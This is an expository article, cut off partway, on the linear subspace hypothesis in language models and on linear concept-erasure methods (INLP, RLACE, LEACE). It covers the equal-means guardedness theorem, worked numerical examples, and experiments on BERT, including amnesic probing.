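# Linear subspaces in language models and the information that survives linear erasure

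## What the linear subspace hypothesis claims

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers that encodes properties of the text, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, whether a word is a verb, or whether a name is a woman's. The linear subspace hypothesis is the conjecture that all the information in the list about one such property lies in a linear subspace, a flat region that usually takes up only a few of the available dimensions. If that is right, simple arithmetic should delete the property and leave the rest intact. When researchers have tried this, a classifier could often still predict the property afterwards. How much this result counts against the hypothesis depends on the hypothesis's exact wording, which has changed over the years.

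### Representations, probes and subspaces

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. The vector for one token at one layer is a *representation*. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), the representation of token $i$ at layer $l$ is

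$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l,$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention part and $f$ the output of its feed-forward part. Each layer adds to the vector it receives.

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a weighted sum of vectors derived from other tokens, with larger weights for those that better match a query computed from the token's own vector. For example, the fragment "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are". The model predicts the next word from the vector of the last token, "cabinet", which is singular, so the information that the subject is plural has to come from "keys", and attention can carry it to "cabinet". In models that generate text from left to right, attention uses only the current and earlier positions (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). Models such as BERT, which fill in missing words, use positions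 on both sides.

The feed-forward part, by contrast, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes as acting on each token independently. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix. A common choice of function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Given two entries $x_1$ and $x_2$, two ReLU units are enough to compute

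$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)=|x_1-x_2|,$$

a quantity that no linear operation on $x_1$ and $x_2$ can produce.

Here, a *concept* is a labelled property of the input, such as grammatical number. A *probe* is a classifier trained to predict a concept from representations. A linear probe computes $w\cdot h+b$ and predicts "plural" when the result is positive, so its boundary between singular and plural is flat. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can have a curved boundary. Suppose plural nouns have the representations $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, and singular nouns have $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. No straight line separates the plurals from the singulars. But $|x_1-x_2|$ equals 1 for both plurals and 0 for both singulars, so a nonlinear probe can classify all four correctly, and so can a linear probe applied to the output of the feed-forward computation above. *A Philosophical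 Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses that both kinds of probe give only correlational evidence. A successful probe shows that the concept can be predicted from the vector, but not whether the model uses that information.

A linear subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat that passes through the origin. Projection splits a vector $h$ into a part inside the subspace and a remainder at right angles to it. For a line along the unit vector $g$, the part inside is $(h\cdot g)g$. With $h=(2,1)$ and $g=(0.6,0.8)$, the product $h\cdot g$ is 2, so the part inside is $(1.2,1.6)$ and the remainder is $(0.8,-0.6)$. Deleting the subspace means keeping only the remainder. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the hypothesis with an imaginary model whose representations have two coordinates, one for the verb (walk or go) and one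 for its number. Setting the number coordinate to zero moves "walk" and "walks" to the same point but keeps "walk" and "go" apart.

### From a gender direction to a general hypothesis

The idea comes from work on word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) wanted to remove gender stereotypes from a 300-dimensional embedding built on Google News articles. They took ten word pairs, including she–he, woman–man and daughter–son, and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The ten differences were not parallel, as they would be if gender were a single direction, partly because words have other uses (one can "man the station"). But one principal component, the axis that best summarises the ten differences, explained most of their variance.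 Bolukbasi and colleagues took it as the gender direction $g$, claiming only that it "largely captures gender", and removed the component along $g$ from words that ought to be neutral, such as "receptionist".

Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, named the assumption and pointed out that nobody had tested it. Their comparison with nonlinear methods supported it. They too wrote of a subspace with "most" of the gender bias. As Guerner and colleagues later state it, the hypothesis covers any concept in a language model, and the subspace contains *all* of the information about that concept. They credit this version to Bolukbasi and colleagues, who had claimed less. The change from "most" to "all" matters for everything that follows, because a small trace of gender outside the subspace would contradict only the stronger claim.

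A broader idea, the linear representation hypothesis, developed at the same time. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks represent features, roughly the meaningful properties of an input, as directions. If feature $i$ has direction $W_i$ and is present with strength $x_i$, the representation is the sum $x_1W_1+x_2W_2+\dots$ Their best-known evidence came from earlier work on word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". They also argued that linear representations suit the architecture, because matrix multiplications make up most of a network's computation and a unit in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature is a direction. There can be more features than dimensions if few features are active at once and the network tolerates some interference between directions that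 are only nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. The phrase was also ambiguous. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the original definition had mixed up two ideas: that every feature is one-dimensional, and that features add and scale linearly. Olah regards the second as the one that matters, and it allows features with two or more dimensions. The linear subspace hypothesis explicitly allows them too. For example, a model that arranges the days of the week in a circle has no single "day" direction, but the circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace.

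The claim is also ambiguous about how many features it covers. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguished a weak form, in which some or many of a network's features are linear directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. Smith judged the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, because finding many linear features is little evidence about the ones nobody has found. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title. Smith also admitted that the evidence for the weak form shows roughly that one can often find a network that represents something with a direction. That is hard to dispute or refute. Lee and colleagues observe that when someone produces a nonlinear feature, of which there are now several examples, a defender of the weak form can always reply that it was not one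 of the "some".

The strong and weak forms differ over how many concepts are linear, while the linear subspace hypothesis concerns how much of the information about a single concept is linear. A network could have a direction for every concept it uses, which satisfies the strong form, and still fail the subspace hypothesis because it also encodes the same concepts nonlinearly elsewhere in the vector.

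### Four claims that run together

Much of the confusion goes away if one gives separate names to four claims about a model and a concept:

- *Readability*: a linear probe can predict the concept from the representation.
- *Completeness*: some linear subspace holds all the information about the concept, so that what lies outside it predicts the concept no better than a guess.
- *Use*: the model's later computation depends on the contents of that subspace.
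- *Generality*: all this is true of every concept, and not only of number, gender and the other favourites of the literature.

Completeness is the linear subspace hypothesis proper. It means that $I(C;PH)=0$, where $C$ is the value of the concept, $H$ is the representation and $P$ is the projection that deletes the subspace. The mutual information between the concept and what remains is then zero, so no predictor, however nonlinear, can use what remains to predict the concept better than chance. The whole space is also a linear subspace and trivially contains everything, so completeness is a substantive claim only when the subspace is small. Guerner and colleagues set its dimension to one less than the number of values the concept can take, so it is a line when the concept has two values.

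A linear probe can read a feature from a subspace that doesn't hold all the information about that feature. Suppose a model encodes grammatical number in its first coordinate, as $+1$ or $-1$, and again in the next two coordinates, in the four-point pattern described earlier. A linear probe on the first coordinate scores perfectly. If that coordinate is deleted, linear probes fail, but a nonlinear probe can still read number from the other two. A subspace can also hold all the information without being linearly readable. If the model encoded number only in the four-point pattern, the plane of those two coordinates would hold all the information, but no linear probe could read it.

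A model can store a feature linearly, in the sense of Elhage and colleagues, without a linear probe being able to read it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider a representation that is a sum of $m$ feature directions, of which at most $k$ are active at a time. About $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions suffice for nonlinear decoding, but reading every feature with a linear probe requires nearly $k^2$ times a logarithm. Ten times as many active features would therefore require roughly ten times the dimensions for nonlinear decoding and roughly a hundred times for linear decoding. So when a nonlinear probe outperforms a linear one, the model may still have stored the concept as a direction, with too much interference from other features for a linear probe to read it accurately.

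The phrase "the direction of a concept" is ambiguous. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the direction a probe reads and the direction along which representations move when the concept changes are different mathematical objects. For example, multiplying the first coordinate of every representation by ten also multiplies the first entry of the vector from "singular" to "plural" by ten, but divides the first entry of an equivalent probe by ten. A researcher who wants to delete a concept therefore has to decide which direction to delete.

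Readability can be tested by training a probe, without erasure. Erasure most directly tests completeness. A researcher deletes the candidate subspace, trains new probes on what remains, and checks whether they perform better than chance. If they don't, the result supports completeness only to the extent that those probes could have detected any remaining information. If they do, the hypothesis may be false, or the researcher may have deleted the wrong subspace or one that was too small.

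Correlation between concepts also makes the hypothesis ambiguous. Guerner and colleagues describe a toy language in which "go" occurs only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. Deleting the number coordinate leaves all 0.88 bits of information about number, because the verb alone determines it. Removing that information would require deleting the verb too. So "all the information about a concept" can mean everything that helps to predict the concept, or only the part of the vector that encodes it. On the first reading, the hypothesis fails almost wherever a concept correlates with anything else, which makes it rather uninteresting. Guerner and colleagues use the second reading. They break the correlation by pairing the part of the vector that encodes the concept with the rest of the vector independently, and then measure the information.

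Erasure can also provide evidence about use if we run the rest of the model on the edited representations and observe its predictions. Further argument is needed to show that any change in the output comes from losing the concept and not from damage to something else. No finite number of successful erasures can prove generality, though one clean failure would refute it.

### What a testable claim has to fix

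Lee and colleagues want to replace the general question of whether the linear representation hypothesis is true, which they consider ill-defined, with many specific ones. Each must name a model $M$, a location $l$ in it (such as a layer), a feature $f$ and a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. It must also say whether it concerns the formation of a representation, the path from input to vector, or its use, the path from vector to output. A claim about formation is true when there are a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ such that

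$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell_f(W\,\mathrm{emb}(x)+b,\;y_f(x))\big]\le\varepsilon,$$

that is, when some linear predictor of the feature's true value $y_f(x)$ has an average loss below a tolerance chosen in advance. A claim about use is true when a specified edit to the representation produces the corresponding change in the model's output: turn singular into plural inside, and the verb that comes out should change with it.

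Changing any of the four items can reverse the conclusion about whether a feature is linear. Lee and colleagues' best case for specifying the feature is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes reached 99 per cent accuracy at the fourth layer when they had to tell "my piece" from "your piece", but only 62 to 75 per cent when they had to tell black pieces from white ones, which on its own would suggest a nonlinear code. A piece is black if it is mine and black is to move, or yours and white is to move, so the two labellings are related by the same four-point pattern as before. The dataset also matters, since one set of word embeddings solved 75 per cent of the analogies in an early test but under 30 per cent in a larger one. Location matters because the mathematical arguments for linearity mostly concern a model's last layer, while experiments tend to find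 the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

Other evidence also supports the split between formation and use. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla took vectors that researchers add to a model's representations to steer its output towards a concept, and checked whether they matched that concept's features in a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks representations into many separate directions. Across 950 concepts, the right feature appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4 per cent of the time. The autoencoder could be partly responsible, but the result counts against inferring from successful steering that one has found how the model represents the concept.

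Of the four claims, the definition makes readability and use precise, splits generality into separate cases, and leaves out completeness. A concept counts as linearly represented if some linear predictor does well enough, even if the vector also contains a second, nonlinear copy elsewhere. To make the linear subspace hypothesis testable in the same way, one would also have to specify the size of the subspace, which kinds of probe can be used on the rest of the vector, and how far above chance they can score before the hypothesis fails.

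## How linear erasure works and what it guarantees

Deleting a concept with a linear edit requires deciding which directions to delete and when to stop. Bolukbasi and colleagues relied on hand-picked word pairs, whereas later methods learn the directions from labelled representations. The three that matter most here are INLP (iterative nullspace projection), RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). LEACE has a theorem that gives the exact conditions under which linear probes fail. This guarantee is weaker than the phrase "perfect linear erasure" suggests, and it is compatible with many of the cases in which an erased concept later seems to return.

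### INLP: delete what the probe used, then train another

A linear probe with weights $w$ reads a representation $h$ only through the product $w\cdot h$. If one deletes the component of $h$ along $w$, the product is zero for every input and the probe is useless. The vectors for which $w\cdot h=0$ make up the probe's nullspace. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this into a procedure:

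1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept.
2. Project every representation onto the probe's nullspace.
3. Train a new probe on the projected representations, and repeat until no probe beats always guessing the most common class.

One round of INLP is rarely enough, because other directions usually predict the concept too. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. The first coordinate $x$ and the label $c$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, chosen independently at random, and the second coordinate is $y=x+c$. The four equally likely points are $(1,2)$ and $(-1,0)$ with a positive label, and $(1,0)$ and $(-1,-2)$ with a negative one. The best probe computes $y-x$, which equals the label. INLP therefore deletes the direction $(-1,1)$, and the points land on the diagonal at $1.5$, $0.5$, $-0.5$ and $-1.5$ in both coordinates, with labels plus, minus, plus, minus.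 A new probe can still classify three of the four correctly by labeling only the point at $1.5$ positive, so INLP deletes the diagonal as well, and nothing remains. Deleting only $y$ at the start would have removed all information about the label and left $x$ untouched.

The waste is larger on real data. Ravfogel and colleagues labelled 7,500 GloVe word embeddings as male-biased, 7,500 as female-biased and 7,500 as neutral. A linear classifier could at first tell the male-biased words from the female-biased ones perfectly, but after 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3 per cent. The researchers inferred that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions.

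### RLACE: find the deletion that hurts the best probe most

Two years later an overlapping group withdrew that inference. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set erasure up as a game between a probe with weights $\theta$ and an opponent who chooses a projection $P$ that deletes at most $k$ dimensions:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}_k}\;\sum_n \ell\big(c_n,\;\theta\cdot P h_n\big).$$

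In RLACE, a probe is trained to minimize the total loss $\ell$ while an opponent chooses which $k$-dimensional subspace to delete in order to maximize it. INLP deletes the direction the current probe uses, whereas RLACE searches for a deletion after which even the best probe does badly. The researcher picks the smallest $k$ that achieves this.

For least-squares regression, the game has an exact solution, which is to delete the single direction given by the covariance between the representations and the label. In the dataset above, that direction is $(0,1)$, the $y$ axis, whereas INLP began with $(-1,1)$. The best predictor and the best deletion are generally different directions, and Ravfogel and colleagues used this difference to prove that INLP can delete more dimensions than necessary.

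They found no such formula for classification, and the game is also awkward to optimise because the average of two projection matrices is usually not a projection matrix. RLACE therefore allows these averages too. The enlarged set, called the Fantope, consists of symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. The algorithm repeatedly takes a gradient step on the probe to lower its loss, takes one on the matrix to raise that loss, and moves the matrix back into the allowed set.

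The researchers tested both methods on short biographies labeled with gender and profession. They used BERT's last-layer representation of each biography, reduced to 300 dimensions.

| Erasure | Dimensions deleted | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.32 | 79.14 |
| INLP | 1 | 98.98 | 79.09 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.21 | 71.94 |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.48 | 78.86 |
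| Always guess the commonest class | – | 53.52 | 30.0 |

Removing one well-chosen direction stopped a linear probe from predicting gender and barely reduced the profession classifier's accuracy. INLP had to remove about a hundred directions, and profession accuracy fell by seven points. The number of rounds INLP takes is therefore a poor estimate of the dimension of a concept's subspace. The result covers only linear probes, so it doesn't show whether all information about gender was removed.

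Ravfogel and colleagues also ran RLACE on the raw pixels of small photographs of faces. To erase "glasses", the projection put something like sunglasses on every face. This works as well as removing the glasses would, because a linear classifier fails once the faces with glasses and the faces without have the same average pixel values, as the LEACE theorem shows.

### The equal-means theorem

The respect is the average. Take a concept $C$ with values 0 and 1, write $H$ for the representation, and let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ be the mean representations of the two classes. Belrose and colleagues proved that three conditions are equivalent:

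- The representations are linearly guarded: for every convex loss, no linear predictor does better than the best constant guess.
- The class means are equal, $\mu_0=\mu_1$.
- Every coordinate of $H$ has zero covariance with $C$.

A loss is convex if the loss of an average score is never more than the average of the individual scores' losses. Cross-entropy, squared error and the hinge loss used in support vector machines are all convex.

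Here is why equal means imply guardedness. Take any linear predictor, with score $w\cdot h+b$.

1. By convexity, its average loss within a class is at least the loss it would have if every member of the class received the class's average score.
2. Because the score is linear, the average score of class $c$ is $w\cdot\mu_c+b$.
3. If both means equal $\mu$, that number is the same for both classes, so the predictor does no better than the constant guess $w\cdot\mu+b$.
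4. The best constant guess is at least as good as this one.

In one line, with $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $\mathcal{L}_\tau$ for the loss of the best constant guess,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(w\cdot H+b,\,C)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(w\cdot\mu_C+b,\,C)\big]\;=\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(w\cdot\mu+b,\,C)\big]\;\ge\;\mathcal{L}_\tau .$$

For the converse it is enough to find one convex loss that a linear predictor can improve whenever the means differ. Cross-entropy will do. Let $p$ be the share of examples in class 1, so that the best constant guess gives every example the probability $p$. Now add a small multiple $t$ of $w\cdot h$ to the constant score. At $t=0$ the expected loss changes at the rate

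$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-C)\,(w\cdot H)\big]=-\,w\cdot\mathrm{Cov}(H,C).$$

Choose $w=\mathrm{Cov}(H,C)$, and the rate is minus the squared length of the covariance vector. Unless that vector is zero, a small step lowers the loss below that of the best constant guess, so the representations are not guarded. The link between covariance and means is a line of algebra:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(H,C)=\mathbb{E}[HC]-\mathbb{E}[H]\,\mathbb{E}[C]=p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

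One side is zero exactly when the other is. With more than two classes the same argument goes through one class at a time.

A binary concept is therefore linearly guarded exactly when the difference in class means, $\delta=\mu_1-\mu_0$, is zero. EleutherAI, a research group that helped to develop LEACE, later showed more specifically that any linear predictor that beats a constant must have weights with a positive inner product with $\delta$. INLP is slow because each round removes only the part of $\delta$ that lies along the current probe's weights. If those weights are nearly perpendicular to $\delta$, the round barely brings the class means closer together, even if it ruins an excellent probe.

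An affine edit, which multiplies $h$ by a matrix $P$ and adds a constant, achieves guardedness if and only if $P\delta=0$. Marks and Tegmark concluded in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that a projection that deletes a single dimension must delete $\delta$ to defeat all linear probes. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues had already tried this deletion, without the theorem, in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022). One projection along $\delta$ guarded gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. *MidSteer* (2026), a framework for steering generative models, uses the covariance condition to define what an affine edit should control.

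### LEACE: the smallest edit that makes the means equal

Many matrices satisfy $P\delta=0$, including the one that sets everything to zero. LEACE is the one that moves the representations least, measured by the mean squared distance between the original and the edited vector. With $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of $H$, and $W=(\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}$, where $+$ marks the pseudoinverse (the ordinary inverse if the representations vary in every direction), Belrose and colleagues derive

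$$r(h)=h-W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,\big(h-\mathbb{E}[H]\big).$$

Reading from the right, the formula does the following:

1. **Whiten.** Subtract the mean and multiply by $W$. Every direction now has variance 1, and no two coordinates are correlated.
2. **Project.** $\Pi$ is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened directions that covary with the label. It picks out the part to be removed.
3. **Unwhiten.** $W^{+}$ turns that part back into the original units, and the formula subtracts it from $h$.

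For two classes and an invertible $\Sigma$ this simplifies to

$$r(h)=h-\delta\;\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mathbb{E}[H])}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

LEACE moves the vector along $\delta$, by a distance that depends on a linear score with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which are the weights of the least-squares probe. The formula therefore uses both of the directions that Yao, Li and Liu distinguish. It subtracts along the direction in which representations move, by an amount computed from the direction a probe reads.

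An orthogonal projection uses $\delta$ for both jobs and treats everything along $\delta$ as part of the concept, so it can remove too much. In the dataset where $y=x+c$, the means differ only in $y$, so the orthogonal projection sets $y$ to 0, moving the points an average squared distance of 2. But $y$ is partly a copy of $x$, which has nothing to do with the label. LEACE subtracts only $y-x$, which is $c$, so each point ends at $(x,x)$ and the average squared distance is 1. Both edits remove the label completely, but LEACE preserves more of the other information. Its projection is oblique because the points move vertically onto a diagonal line rather than at a right angle to it. This is allowed because guardedness constrains only which direction the edit must collapse, not where the points land.

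An oblique projection can lengthen a (centred) vector, which an orthogonal projection never does. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to every layer of language models, the representations in some models grew until the computation broke down, and the researchers had to blend in some of the orthogonal projection.

For a concept with $k$ values, the differences between the class means span at most $k-1$ dimensions, and LEACE deletes at most that many. Guerner and colleagues set the same limit on the size of a concept's subspace. With 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and a linear probe could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one.

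### Four points and one nonlinear layer

Let class 0 consist of the points $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and class 1 of $(2,3)$ and $(2,-3)$, all equally likely. The class means are $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$, so $\delta=(2,0)$. The overall mean is $(1,0)$. The first coordinate has variance 1, the second has variance 5, and they are uncorrelated:

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad r(x,y)=(x,y)-(x-1,\,0)=(1,\,y).$$

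Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, LEACE is here the orthogonal projection plus a constant. It sets the first coordinate to 1 for every point. Class 0 is now $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, class 1 is $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$, and both means are $(1,0)$. By the theorem, no linear predictor can have a lower convex loss than a constant guess.

The classes are still perfectly distinct, however. The second coordinate is small in class 0 and large in class 1, in either direction, and two ReLU units can measure its size:

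$$\mathrm{ReLU}(y)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-y)=|y|=\begin{cases}1&\text{in class 0,}\\3&\text{in class 1.}\end{cases}$$

A linear probe on that layer's output separates the classes without error by checking whether the sum exceeds 2, so one nonlinear layer has made the concept linearly separable again. The edited points still carry the full bit of information about the class, so completeness in the earlier sense fails even though linear guardedness holds, as the method guarantees.

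The theorem extends to polynomial predictors. According to *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025), a predictor of degree $N$ cannot beat a constant guess if the classes have the same moments up to order $N$, meaning the averages of all products of up to $N$ coordinates. LEACE equalises only the first-order moments. In the example, the average of $y^2$ is 1 in class 0 and 9 in class 1, so a quadratic probe still succeeds. Erasers that target such differences are no longer linear.

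### Loss is not accuracy

Even after erasure, a linear rule can classify the points more accurately than a constant guess. The rule "class 1 if $y>2$" gets three of the four edited points right, missing only $(1,-3)$, while a constant guess gets two.

This does not contradict the theorem, because the number of errors is not a convex loss. A point on the wrong side of the boundary counts as one error however far away it is, whereas convex losses increase with that distance. The hinge loss, for example, is zero for a point at least one unit on the correct side and rises by one for every unit short of that. With the score $y-2$, three of the points have zero loss, and $(1,-3)$, whose score is $-5$, has a loss of 6. The average loss is 1.5, which is worse than the loss of 1 from a constant score of zero.

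A linear classifier can be highly accurate even when a representation is linearly guarded. Suppose that on some coordinate class 0 always has the value 0, and class 1 has the value 1 in 99 cases out of 100 and $-99$ in the remaining one. Both classes have mean 0, so the coordinate is linearly guarded. But the rule "class 1 if the value exceeds ½" is right 99.5 per cent of the time when the classes are equally common. Real representations are presumably less extreme, but a researcher who reports probe accuracy is still not measuring the quantity that LEACE controls.

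Belrose and colleagues also list a fairness criterion, statistical parity for every linear classifier, as equivalent to equal class means. In their proof (Appendix C), parity means that the average of the linear score $w\cdot h+b$ is the same in every class. Decisions made by applying a threshold to the score can still differ between classes. For example, the rule $y>2$ selects half of class 1 and none of class 0, although the average of $y$ is zero in both.

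Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, note that a very small advantage in loss can go with perfect accuracy. A classifier that gives the correct label a probability barely above one half is always right, but its cross-entropy is almost that of a coin toss. They define a second kind of guardedness, in terms of accuracy, which does constrain decisions. If the two classes are equally common and no linear rule beats guessing by more than $\varepsilon$, then for any binary linear classifier, the differences between the classes in the yes rate and the no rate add up to at most $4\varepsilon$. The four edited points reach this limit exactly, since the best rule has an advantage of ¼ and the two rates differ by ½ each. INLP's original definition of guarding also used accuracy, but INLP only approaches its condition by trial, whereas LEACE satisfies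 its own by construction.

### New data and subgroups

LEACE computes the means in its formula from a sample, and its guarantee is exact on that sample. A linear probe trained and tested on the same sample must therefore fail, and its failure is not evidence about anything else. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked this on image embeddings with 85 pairs of facial attributes. For every pair, probes on the fitting data ranked a random positive example above a random negative one exactly half the time. On new faces, linear probes did slightly better because the sample means are only estimates. The squared error left in the mean difference grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of examples.

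Equal means across the whole dataset also don't imply equal means within any part of it. The INLP paper had already noted that a set of biographies can be guarded for gender as a whole while gender remains predictable among the nurses. He and colleagues show that this is unavoidable when labels are correlated. Suppose 80 per cent of the women in a dataset and 20 per cent of the men are nurses, and some linear score is one unit higher for nurses than for others, among women and men alike. If the score carried no other information about gender, women would average 0.6 higher than men because more of them are nurses. Guardedness requires the two averages to be equal, so women must average 0.6 lower than men in the same profession, and anyone who knows the profession can use the score to predict gender. Avoiding this requires removing the linear information about profession too.

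He and colleagues tested the argument on chest X-rays, where the diagnosis was a collapsed lung and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. They fitted LEACE on the same embeddings they then attacked, to rule out sampling error. Within each diagnosis, a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis could still rank patients by tube status somewhat better than chance (0.5), scoring 0.564 and 0.530. Their variant of LEACE, which must give up equal means overall to equalise them within each diagnosis, brought the scores to 0.502 and 0.483.

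The biographies show a similar effect. Belrose and colleagues measured how often a classifier correctly recognised members of each profession, and compared the rates for women and men. Erasing gender cut the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158, even though the representations were as guarded as before.

### A classifier stacked on a softmax

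Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell found that removing linear gender information from representations does not always stop a linear profession classifier's answers from revealing gender. Under a condition, removal is enough when the classifier gives yes-or-no answers, but this guarantee fails when there are more than two possible answers. Earlier work had assumed that the answers would be free of gender information because every step appears to be linear.

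If the classifier gives a yes-or-no answer, it divides the space with one flat boundary. A later classifier that receives only this answer can keep it, reverse it or ignore it, so the pair amounts to a single linear rule on the representation. If the representations are guarded against linear rules with a threshold, so that no such rule can predict the concept, the pair can't predict it either. Equal class means don't ensure this. On the four edited points, for example, the answer to "is $y>2$?" helps predict the class.

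A classifier with three or more answers computes a linear score for each one, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The scores are still guarded, because any linear function of guarded representations is guarded, but choosing the largest score is a nonlinear step that can make the class linearly recoverable. For example, if three answers have scores $y$, $-y$ and $2$ on the same four edited points, the first answer scores highest at $y=3$, the second at $y=-3$, and the third at $y=1$ and $y=-1$. A linear classifier given only the highest-scoring answer can then assign the first two answers to class 1 and the third to class 0 without error. The softmax probabilities give the same result, because scaling up all the scores brings the highest-scoring answer's probability arbitrarily close to 1.

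*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* gives an example in which the data form clusters in the four quadrants of a plane. Four scores, one for each diagonal direction, identify the quadrant, and the quadrant determines the concept. The general theorem covers any data that hyperplanes can divide into regions with a single label each. For such data, there is a multiclass classifier whose predictions reveal a binary concept almost entirely, no matter which linear guard is used.

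To test whether BERT's representations are like this, the researchers used RLACE to erase gender from its representations of the biographies, then trained two stacked classifiers together. The first had between 2 and 64 possible outputs, and the second predicted gender from the first one's output. With 4 to 8 outputs, the pair recovered gender almost completely. Because the first classifier was trained to pass gender on, the experiment shows that a classifier can leak gender after erasure, but not that an ordinary profession classifier would leak as much. In the separate test with pairs of professions, classifiers trained only to tell the two professions apart leaked far less gender information than the original representations contained.

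Belrose and colleagues accept the result and correctly reply that such a stack, which amounts to a small neural network with one hidden layer, is not linear. But a language model isn't linear either. Its output layer is a softmax over the whole vocabulary, and a representation edited in an early layer first passes through many feed-forward blocks, any of which could in principle compute something like $|y|$.

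## What later layers recover after an erasure

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT's later layers recover an erased concept. They erased the concept at one layer, ran the remaining layers as usual, and trained new probes on each of them. Some probes predicted the concept nearly as well as they would have without the erasure, and others did little better than guessing. The outcome depended on the layer, the concept, and whether the word being probed was masked in the input.

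### Amnesic probing

The recovery test was part of a larger study of whether BERT uses grammatical information to predict words. An ordinary probe can't show this, so Elazar and colleagues proposed *amnesic probing*, which erases a concept from the representations, lets the model predict words from what remains, and measures how much the predictions change. They used INLP to erase six concepts: coarse part of speech (12 tags, such as noun and verb), fine-grained part of speech (45 tags), a word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence (41 labels), named-entity type (19 labels), whether a word begins a phrase, and whether it ends one.

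Any large edit can harm a model, so two controls help show whether the damage comes from losing the concept. The first deletes the same number of randomly chosen directions. If this does as much damage as the erasure, the erasure's damage is not evidence that the concept matters. The second gives the model the correct labels as extra inputs and trains its later layers to use them. If accuracy returns, the missing label information is enough to explain the drop.

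Every experiment had two versions. In the visible version, BERT reads the whole sentence, including the word it has to predict, and gets 94 per cent of words right. In the masked version, a special marker replaces that word, so BERT has to infer it from the context and gets 57 per cent right. BERT's training mostly uses masking, whereas probing studies mostly use visible words.

Erasing coarse part of speech from the last layer in the masked version cut word-prediction accuracy from 56.98 to 33.28 per cent, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 54.55. Accuracy fell from 78 to 4 per cent on conjunctions, but only from 43 to 34 on nouns. Predictions such as "and" and "of" changed to "rotate" and "say". Erasing information about where phrases begin lowered word-prediction accuracy by less than one point, although a probe could identify these beginnings with 85.5 per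 cent accuracy. Across the six concepts, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of erasure.

### Erasure at one layer, probes on the later ones

To erase fine-grained part of speech or grammatical relations, INLP had to delete most of BERT's 768 dimensions. Elazar and colleagues left these two concepts out of the recovery test and ran it on the other four:

1. Run BERT up to layer $i$ and fit INLP to the representations there.
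2. Apply the projection to the words' representations. The special tokens that BERT adds to every text stay unedited.
3. Run the remaining layers without further changes.
4. Train a new probe on each layer after $i$, and compare its accuracy with normal accuracy at that layer.

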